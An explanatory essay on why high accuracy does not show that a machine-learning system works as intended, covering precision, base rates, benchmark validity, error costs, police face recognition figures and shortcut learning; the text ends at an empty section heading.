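# Accuracy and trust in algorithmic systems: why a high score does not show that a model works as intended

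## What does an accuracy figure say, and what must be added before it supports trust?

Accuracy is the most common measure of how well an algorithmic system performs a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, screening X-rays for disease or answering examination questions. It is the share of test cases on which the system's output matches the answer recorded as correct. Researchers use it to compare systems, and companies, public bodies and courts often treat a high score as a reason to trust a system. The score describes only past outputs on one collection of cases, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions about other cases, or to act on the output, needs further assumptions and some evidence that they hold.

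### How accuracy is measured

Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers let a program, the model, adjust itself to a large number of examples instead of writing the rules by hand. They keep some examples, called the test set, out of training and use them afterwards to test the model. To calculate accuracy, the evaluator counts the outputs that match the recorded answer (or label) and divides by *n*, the number of cases in the test set.

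Accuracy weighs every case equally, so a missed tumour counts no more than a false alarm. It also depends on the recorded answers, some of which may be wrong, and a correct prediction counts as an error when it contradicts one of those.

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes, which accuracy groups into correct and incorrect. In an invented example, a hospital tests a program on 200 chest X-rays, 40 of them from patients recorded as having pneumonia.

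| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the X-ray | 32 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) | 48 |
| Program does not flag it | 8 (false negatives) | 144 (true negatives) | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The program is right on 32 + 144 = 176 X-rays out of 200, an accuracy of 88 percent. Its detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real cases that it flags (32 of 40, or 80 percent). Its false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that it wrongly flags (16 of 160, or 10 percent). Its precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real (32 of 48, or 67 percent). One flagged patient in three therefore has no pneumonia, which the accuracy figure alone does not reveal. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the condition (here 20 percent),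 and falls when the condition is rarer, even if the program stays the same.

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that 80 percent of the cases given an 80 percent probability turn out true. A calibrated system can still be uninformative. If 40 of the 200 X-rays show pneumonia, a program that gives every X-ray a 20 percent chance of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

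### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and reliance is what that person does with its output. The review *Trust in automation* (2004) describes trust as a guide to reliance, particularly when a machine is too complex for its users to understand completely. But Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may still have to rely on a system they have little trust in, for example when their employer makes it compulsory.

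Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every output of a very accurate system will get good results but won't meet this definition, because she would accept the wrong outputs too. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or overlook evidence of a problem it failed to flag.

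Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, that of deserving to be trusted or relied on. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this, and also agree that trust and trustworthiness vary with the task and the situation. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the idea more precise. A user always trusts a system to do something in particular, such as give correct answers or avoid discriminating by race, which the paper calls a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted only if it results from that capability. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic program because it has a handsome interface would keep trusting it if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even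 if the program is good.

On their account, a model with 50 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no question can earn some trust, even though it does no better than a coin flip. Suppose that its correct answers fall mostly within one group of loan applicants, and that the loan officer knows which group. She can then use the model for that group and ignore it elsewhere. To do this, she needs a way to tell the cases the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, which a single overall percentage does not give her.

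We can now take "works as intended" to mean that the system keeps the contract its users have in mind. This requires several things beyond a high score, and one is that the system does the right task. A model learns to predict a target, the recorded quantity in its data, which is often a stand-in for what people care about. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex concept onto data that represent it badly or have nothing to do with it. They report that companies now use AI to infer, among other things, job applicants' employability from video interviews. A high score on such a target shows that the model agrees with the labels, but not that the labels measure what people care about.

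The system must also reach its answers for the right reasons. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that makes decisions by the number of commas in a text. If that number happens to correlate with the right answer throughout the data, this shortcut won't lower the model's score. The system must also work in the places and for the people it is meant to serve. A medical classifier can do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with rarer features. Any such difference between the test cases and the cases in use is a distribution shift. Finally, the outcome of acting on the output must be acceptable, and counting matches between outputs and labels cannot establish that.

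### From a score to a conclusion

Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone whose only evidence is a test score is in effect trusting the test. They list that person's assumptions: the labels are correct, the cases are representative, the world has not changed much since the test, and a good result on the chosen metric implies the capability in question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, revised August 2026) develops this kind of list into a general method for benchmarks, which are standard tests made up of a problem, a fixed set of data, a scoring rule and a public ranking of models.

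They take the method from psychological testing. A psychologist gives people a set of puzzles, reads the result as a sign of general cognitive ability, and an employer perhaps uses it to choose among candidates. The reading and the use both go beyond the number of puzzles solved, and both need a justification. For benchmarks Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same thought as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models imply a conclusion when combined with certain assumptions, called validity conditions. On this view, validity is a property of the inference, not the benchmark, so the same score may be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. To apply this view, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

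The same few steps recur in most arguments from a score, each with its own conditions.

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model does equally well on new cases from the same source | The test data are independent of the model; the cases are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It does equally well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about other metrics |
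| Conceptualization | It does equally well at the task for which the benchmark stands | The problem set to the model describes the task; the data represent the task's categories; the metric reflects success at the task |
| Decision | People should use the scores, by a stated rule, for a stated purpose | The rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful effects on the wider system |

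These conditions are sufficient, and weaker ones will sometimes do. An argument from a score to a decision needs every step to hold, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge, which can't be crossed if one span fails. This scheme has no separate row for whether a model reaches its answers on the right grounds. A shortcut shows up mainly at extrapolation, on data where the convenient feature no longer predicts the right answer. The later sections examine the conditions that fail most often.

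Generalization is the best understood step because it is a matter of statistics. If the model has had no contact with the test cases, and the cases are independent draws from one population, the law of large numbers ensures that the average over a large enough test set is close to the population average. Published reports often don't make clear which average they are giving. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all the similar questions that might have been in it. The study used 22 large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) and three well-known benchmarks. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because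 it must account for chance in which questions were included. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that two models can therefore differ significantly on the test itself but not on the wider population of questions.

Statistics helps less with the later steps. Extrapolation needs experiments with other data, conceptualization needs an argument about what the task is, and a decision involves value judgments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

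### ImageNet, measured twice

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main worked example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the ImageNet competition, a model had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and researchers took this drop as a measure of progress in image classification generally.

Models that scored well on ImageNet might not do as well on new pictures. For almost a decade people had chosen and adjusted their models by their results on the same test pictures, so the models were no longer independent of the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by recreating the test set with new pictures. They followed the original search procedure and took candidates from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals. Paid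 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed the class in question. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers then drew ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test set, and removed labelling errors by hand. The new test set had 10,000 pictures.

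All the models did worse on them, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Chance in the choice of pictures could account for about one point. The order of the models, on the other hand, hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

The slope is informative. If years of adjustment to the old pictures had caused the drop, the latest models, which had the most of it behind them, ought to have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and they showed how little it takes. They drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels and differing only in how readily the workers had selected the pictures. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was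 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. (A constant loss from adjustment, equal for all models, remains possible. Their data cannot exclude it.)

The new pictures were harder than the old ones, even though the researchers had matched the two sets for selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces this to noise in the measurement. Some unclear pictures from Flickr got a high selection frequency by luck and went into the new test set as matches for clear ones. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each, when a few will come up heads every time and look like coins that always land heads. With 40 new judgments per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old set and 80.7 percent for the new. After correction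 for this bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

The correction removes most of the evidence that the models failed on new pictures of the same kind. If anything, it makes the accuracy figure look more fragile, because a careful team tried to reproduce a test set and a subtle flaw in the matching moved the scores by about eight points.

For extrapolation, Freiesleben and Zezulka consider other collections of images, where again rankings carry over well but absolute scores do not, and small corruptions to a picture can make performance drop sharply. Conceptualization raises different problems. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although by one estimate about a fifth of the pictures could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the competition counted an answer as correct if the label was among the model's five guesses. A model therefore gets full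 credit for a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer" if it guesses that label, even if its other guesses are a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. It gets no credit if it misses the label but names two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign and mailbox behind the dog.

The ImageNet scores support the claim that one model classifies images better than another. A buyer usually wants to know how often a model will be right on the photographs it is given, and the scores are not enough to conclude that the better model will be right on 83 percent of them.

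Even the ranking of models can change from one benchmark to another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared the orders by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, which means that, leaving ties aside, two benchmarks disagree about which model is better for roughly one pair in four. This is partly because some models were trained on material like the test and others were not. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76. But these rankings compare the models after adaptation, so they are of limited help to someone who plans to use a model as it is. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems,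 reports that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding some weak models can also change the order at the top.

### Low scores, and the step to a decision

Interpreting a poor score requires assumptions, just as interpreting a good one does. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship in the household and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the conclusion that such outcomes are unpredictable as an additional step, predictability, with its own conditions: the models must be diverse enough and the data plentiful enough to come near the best possible prediction, and the survey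 must have measured the features that matter.

The conditions are only partly met. The data had 12,942 features for about 4,200 families, a small sample for so many variables. Later interviews with 40 of the families found influences that the survey had not recorded. For example, a network of people outside her immediate family had helped one girl get better grades than the models predicted. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that with the data researchers typically have, predictions of this kind are better than chance but very likely to remain poor.

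Whether an agency should use such predictions to allocate help is a separate question. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a sound interpretation of a score does not justify a use of it, and that the interpretation can still be sound when a use is unacceptable. The pneumonia program, for example, has an accuracy of 88 percent however a hospital uses it. The hospital might reasonably use it to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, because the radiologist will read the others too. If the hospital used it to decide whom to send home, 8 of the 40 patients with pneumonia would go untreated.

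## How can a system be 99 percent accurate and still fail at its task?

In the hospital example, one patient in five had pneumonia. People build many detectors for much rarer things, such as cancer in a screening programme or a wanted person in a crowd. Nearly all the cases that count towards accuracy are then negative, so a detector can be right 99 percent of the time even though most of its alarms are false. A system with a high score can also make very harmful mistakes, because accuracy counts every error the same.

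### Rare conditions

Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. A system is right when it flags a real case or leaves any other case alone, so

accuracy = π × *d* + (1 − π) × (1 − *f*)

If one person in 1,000 has the condition, the detection rate has a weight of only 0.001 in overall accuracy, so a system could miss every case and lose just a tenth of a percentage point.

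Precision follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The chance that a flagged person has the condition is the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm:

precision = π × *d* / (π × *d* + (1 − π) × *f*)

Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 have the condition, and a detector is right 99 percent of the time both for them and for everyone else.

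| | Condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the person | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Detector does not flag the person | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 99 percent. But only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are true, so its precision is 9 percent. A rule that never flags anyone classifies 99,900 people correctly, an accuracy of 99.9 percent.

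Any detector is more accurate than the never-flag rule only if more than half of its alarms are true. The never-flag rule has an accuracy of 1 − π. Subtracting this from the detector's accuracy leaves π × *d* − (1 − π) × *f*, which is the share of all cases that are true alarms minus the share that are false alarms.

A better detection rate would hardly help here. Even if the detector found all 100 cases, its precision would still be 9 percent. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. It would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be true, and to about 0.01 percent, or one in 9,000, for nine in ten to be true.

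The detector is still useful. A flagged person's chance of having the condition is about one in 11, up from one in 1,000, while an unflagged person's chance is about one in 99,000. A doctor could give the 1,098 flagged people a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 98 people with the condition and 10 without, a precision of 91 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If one program misclassifies a harmless shadow as a tumour, another program trained on similar images may well do the same.

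### Unequal costs

In another invented example, a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and can choose between two models. Suppose missing an ill patient does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary check-up. The last column shows the total harm from each model's errors, counting each false alarm as one unit.

| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
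|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 5 | 96.5% | 1,505 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% | 345 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 2,500 |
| Flag everybody | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

Model A is the most accurate option, but it costs more than four times as much as model B. It even costs more than flagging every patient, which is correct for only one in 20.

The figure of 50 is a value judgment that doctors and patients might disagree about, but they may not need to settle it exactly. The two models' errors are equally harmful overall when a miss is 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, so anyone who puts the ratio higher should prefer model B.

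The same reasoning gives a rule for individual patients when a model reports a probability. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill. Leaving her alone has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss), and flagging her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent, which is also the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. A developer who tunes this hospital's model for accuracy will therefore set the threshold about 25 times too high.

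The threshold explains why flagging everybody does better than model A. Five percent of the patients are ill, which is above the 2 percent threshold, so a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient should order the check-up. A model is useful to this hospital if it can identify patients whose risk is below 2 percent. Of the 975 patients that model A does not flag, 30 are ill, or 3.1 percent, which is still above the threshold. Of the 860 that model B does not flag, 0.6 percent are ill.

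The rule requires each cost to be the extra cost of the mistake compared with the right decision for the same patient. The cost of treating an illness therefore counts only if it differs between finding the illness and missing it. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If a model gives a group of patients a 1 percent risk but 10 percent of them are ill, the hospital will send home people it should have examined.

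### Face recognition in British policing

Live face recognition searches for rare cases on a large scale. Cameras film people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of pictures of people the police are looking for. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

South Wales Police used such a system at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and it produced 2,470 alerts. According to BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, 2,297 of them were wrong and 173 were correct, a precision of 7 percent. The force released the figures after *Wired* filed a freedom-of-information request (Fortune, 2018). The chief constable said that nobody was wrongly arrested.

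About 170,000 people were in the city that day. If the cameras had scanned each of them once, the false positive rate would have been about 1.4 percent, with one correct alert for roughly every 1,000 people. Both rates are close to those of the invented detector above. Not counting any wanted people it missed, the system would have been more than 98 percent accurate.

London's Metropolitan Police now reports far fewer false alerts. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the force's newest annual figures. From September 2024 to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and falsely flagged 10 people, a rate of 0.0003 percent. Eight of the 10 were black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of the 10 and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The deployments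 led to 962 arrests.

The 0.0003 percent is a share of all the faces scanned. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that this makes the technology look much more accurate than it is, and prefers the share of alerts that are wrong. For an earlier trial by the same force, it cites Peter Fussey of the University of Essex, who found that 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were wrong. Both rates are legitimate, because a passer-by needs the rate per face to know how likely the system is to flag her by mistake, while an officer needs the rate per alert to decide how far to believe one. In Cardiff, the system wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of faces, and about 93 percent of its alerts were wrong.

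However, the Metropolitan Police's results are now good by either measure. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October, and the entries add up to 2,878 alerts, of which officers confirmed 17 as false. About 50 more are listed as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, precision would be about 98 percent.

The algorithm is one of several things that changed between Cardiff and these results. South Wales Police introduced a new one in late 2017, and half of its matches were confirmed false alarms, according to the trade news site Biometric Update's account of a Cardiff University evaluation. The system still had trouble with crowds, hats, glasses and people moving quickly. Biometric Update's *New NEC algorithm dramatically improves accuracy of South Wales Police facial recognition* reported 10 false matches among 44,468 faces, or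 one in about 4,400, at a later music event in Swansea.

That was a false positive rate about 60 times lower than the estimate for Cardiff. Yet precision rose only to 17 percent, because the system made two correct matches all weekend. If it had found a wanted person in about one of every 1,000 faces, as it did in Cardiff, the same false positive rate would have given a precision of about 82 percent.

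The number of false alerts also depends on the threshold. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with a watchlist of the size the Metropolitan Police uses. Biometric Update reported that a threshold of 0.60 gave about one false alert per 6,000 faces, 0.64 gave none, and 0.58 and 0.56 gave more. At one in 6,000, scanning three million faces would produce 500 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police used 0.64 for every deployment in its 2026 log.

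The size of the watchlist and the quality of its pictures both affect the results. Best Practice AI, a website that collects examples of AI use, reports that South Wales Police blamed the Cardiff errors on poor images from other agencies, including the football body UEFA. According to guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people walk past and, to a lesser extent, on the length of the watchlist. The London lists had roughly 15,000 to 19,000 entries.

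These figures come from different forces, places and years, so they can't show how much each change contributed. The choice of place probably helped too. Nearly all London deployments in 2026 were at what the force calls crime hotspots, where wanted people may be more common than at a football final.

A trial at London railway stations had an equally low rate of false alerts but a very different result. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that after more than 500,000 faces there was still only one false match, and the system had led directly to no arrests. The trial cost £320,000. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist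 used those stations, or perhaps the system failed to recognise those who did, but the false alert rate would be the same in either case.

To tell them apart, the police would need the detection rate, which is difficult to measure on the street because nobody knows which wanted people walked past. A force can estimate it by adding pictures of its own staff to the watchlist, sending those staff past the cameras and counting the alerts. The Metropolitan Police's log has no column for missed people, so the system's excellent precision could go with a high or a low detection rate. The detection rate matters when choosing a threshold, because raising the threshold removes false alerts but also makes the system miss more wanted people.

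Accuracy would not show whether a facial recognition system finds wanted people. In Brixton on 27 February 2026, the cameras scanned an estimated 41,202 faces and produced 25 alerts, none of them confirmed as false. A system that never sent an alert would have classified more than 99.9 percent of those faces correctly, or about 99.88 percent if the cameras had missed as many wanted people as they found.

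A threshold for a similarity score can't be set directly from how bad each kind of error is, because a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. A police force has to test how many true and false alerts each threshold produces. The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate of 0.1 percent or less in most scenarios and lets a senior officer decide what is acceptable for the purpose. Across three million faces, a rate of 0.1 percent would allow 3,000 false alerts, 300 times as many as the Metropolitan Police reported.

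### Other summary measures

Precision corrects the main fault of accuracy for rare conditions because it excludes the many healthy people whom the system correctly leaves unflagged. However, it also excludes the ill people whom the system misses. A system can therefore reach a high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, as model A does. Its precision is 80 percent, against 32 percent for model B, but it misses 30 of the 50 ill patients. Precision measured on a hospital ward may also greatly overstate the system's precision in a screening programme, where fewer people are ill.

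The detection rate reflects those misses. It is 40 percent for model A and 90 percent for model B, and it does not depend on the base rate as long as the real cases are of the same kind. But a model that flags everybody has a detection rate of 100 percent, so the figure means little without the false positive rate. The detection rate is also an average over all real cases, so a model that finds nine tumours in ten may miss mostly the small ones that doctors could still treat.

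Precision and detection rate give every correct alert equal weight, so they do not measure how much the police force gained from the matches. Of the 25 alerts in Brixton, 12 ended in an arrest, three in some other outcome and 10 in no action. An alert that ended in no action may still have been useful, because the watchlist includes people under court orders whom officers only want to check.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of other cases that the system rightly leaves alone:

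balanced accuracy = (*d* + 1 − *f*) / 2

A model that flags no one or everyone has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. Model A gets about 70 percent and model B 90 percent, so B correctly ranks higher for the hospital's purposes. But the detector with a precision of 9 percent still has a balanced accuracy of 99 percent, because the formula doesn't include the base rate.

The measure also implicitly weights misses against false alarms according to the base rate, regardless of how much harm each error causes. With 50 ill patients and 950 healthy ones, one miss lowers the score as much as 19 false alarms do. If only one person in 1,000 is ill, one miss lowers it as much as 999 false alarms.

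The area under the curve (AUC) evaluates systems that give scores, without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means the system ranks every case with the condition above every case without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

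The AUC is useful for comparing how well two systems separate the two groups before anyone has decided how to use them. But it averages over thresholds that no user would choose. If a police force accepts false positive rates only up to 0.1 percent, only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis matters to it. One system might find almost every wanted person within that limit and another almost none, but the difference in this part of the curve would change the AUC by at most 0.001, because the strip is so narrow. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability a model reports would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the model's calibration, so a hospital that used a 2 percent threshold would miss patients it ought to examine.

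### When accuracy is a fair summary

These examples are extreme, and accuracy is a fair summary when the classes are balanced and all errors are equally harmful. The second condition alone ensures that the more accurate system does less harm, whatever the base rate, because total harm is then proportional to the number of errors. Even for the rare condition, if a false alarm were as bad as a miss, never flagging anyone would be better than using the detector, since it would produce 100 errors instead of 1,000. The detector becomes worth using when a miss is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. People who find the never-flag rule absurd are assuming, usually with good reason, that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

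Accuracy is easier to interpret when the classes are balanced. If half of the cases are positive, a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent, so 99 percent is a large improvement. Many familiar benchmarks come close to having balanced classes and equally serious errors. The remade ImageNet test set, for example, had ten pictures in each class, and for someone who only wants to compare image classifiers, confusing two breeds of dog may be about as bad as confusing two kinds of boat.

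But balancing a test set doesn't change the population in which people will use the system. On 500 real cases and 500 others, the 99 percent detector would give 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, so its precision would be 99 percent, compared with 9 percent in the population of 100,000. A buyer who knows the base rate can calculate the precision to expect in use, if the detection rate and the false positive rate stay the same outside the test.

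## Can a model be right for the wrong reasons?

If a model relies on a shortcut, its error rates in use can be very different from those in testing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, calls a correlation spurious if it links the right answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a feature. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from the people around it.

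### Two rules, one score

Two rules that give the same answer on every test case get the same score, even if one depends on the patient's lungs and the other on a mark in the corner of the X-ray. Adding test cases can distinguish them only if the rules give different answers on some of the new cases.

In an invented example, half of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia. The staff put a marker on 95 percent of those X-rays and on no others. One model flags every X-ray with a marker. Another examines the lungs, finds 90 percent of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia. A second hospital has similar patients but uses no markers.

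| | Marker rule, first hospital | Marker rule, second hospital | Lung rule, either hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 0% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 50% | 90% |

The marker rule does better in a test at the first hospital, and the other summary measures would not raise suspicion either, since its precision there is 100 percent. At the second hospital, the rule never flags anyone.

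A model that could use both features would still have little reason to learn about lungs. Of 1,000 X-rays at the first hospital, 525 have no marker, and 25 of those show pneumonia, so the odds of pneumonia without a marker are 1 to 20. A positive finding in the lungs is nine times as likely with pneumonia as without it, which raises the odds to 9 to 20, a probability of 31 percent. That is below 50 percent, so the answer most likely to be correct is still "no pneumonia". A developer who trains for accuracy alone would get a model that ignores the lungs and misses all 25 patients. (With a lower threshold, such as a hospital would choose if a miss were much worse than a false alarm, the lungs would matter again.)

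The Darmstadt survey gives similar reasons why models learn shortcuts. Training supplies images and labels but no instructions about which features to use, and a shortcut is often simpler to learn or less noisy than the relevant feature. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that both sets then often contain the same shortcut. One of their examples is a real pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

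Sometimes models that follow different rules score equally well on a test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models had almost the same test scores but could perform very differently under new conditions, for example on photographs of the retina from a type of camera that was not in the training data. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test. The developer then cannot use the test scores to choose between them.

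### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

Speech recordings make it easy to check for shortcuts, because researchers can remove the speech. Alzheimer's disease affects language, and many researchers have tried to detect it from recordings. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for this purpose, in which patients and healthy people describe the same picture. The researchers adapted a general speech model, wav2vec 2.0, to tell the two groups apart, and it classified 97.2 percent of the recordings correctly. Then they cut out all the speech and joined the silences. A model trained and tested on these silences was right 98.9 percent of the time.

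Long pauses could be a symptom, but the researchers did not give the model the length of each silence. They conclude that the model used background noise and other recording conditions, which must have differed between patients and healthy people.

This result shows that the silences contain enough information to separate the groups, but not that a model trained on speech uses it. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on whether it does. They trained a model only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It was right 83.1 percent of the time about whether the person being interviewed had Alzheimer's disease. On a comparable set of Mandarin recordings, the figure was 64.1 percent. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, since interviewers may talk differently to people with dementia, but that would hardly explain 83 percent.

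Finally, the researchers removed steady background noise and evened out the volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9 to 63.1 percent on the silences and from 97.2 to 82 percent on the full recordings. The same treatment barely changed accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings, so it probably did not remove much useful information. The models therefore seem to learn something about speech itself, but about 15 points of the original accuracy came from the recording conditions.

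In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other widely used collections. They gave a classifier the full recording, only its first second, or only the parts without speech. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the classes, with wav2vec 2.0 features and no noise removal. An F1 score combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1.

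| Collection | What the classifier had to recognise | Speakers | Full recording | First second | No speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

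UCLASS contains only recordings of people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to test whether a classifier can identify the recording site. They found that it can, even without speech. If one clinic supplied most of the patients in a collection and another supplied most of the healthy people, a model could tell the two groups apart by recording site rather than by signs of the condition.

The evidence for the other four collections is mixed. Jouaiti and Ma repeated the test with two other sets of sound features. With all three sets, the TORGO classifier did better without speech than with the full recording, which never happened on the two Parkinson's collections. For Neurovoz, one of those two, the first second of audio is a weak test because 90 percent of the recordings contain speech by then. On DAIC-WOZ, the scores with and without speech are equal but low. About 76 percent of its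 participants are not depressed, so a rule that calls nobody depressed would get an F1 score of about 0.66. The depression classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.75 on the full recordings, so they learned little that a shortcut could explain.

TORGO shows the clearest signs of a shortcut, but it has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set. Loudness was the most important feature, and it depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Yet when Jouaiti and Ma equalised the volume, the score without speech was still 0.92. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, so the gaps between speech might contain some real symptoms. Jouaiti and Ma say they have not shown that such confounding factors explain all of the performance, or identified exactly what the classifiers pick up.

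### Medical questions without the picture

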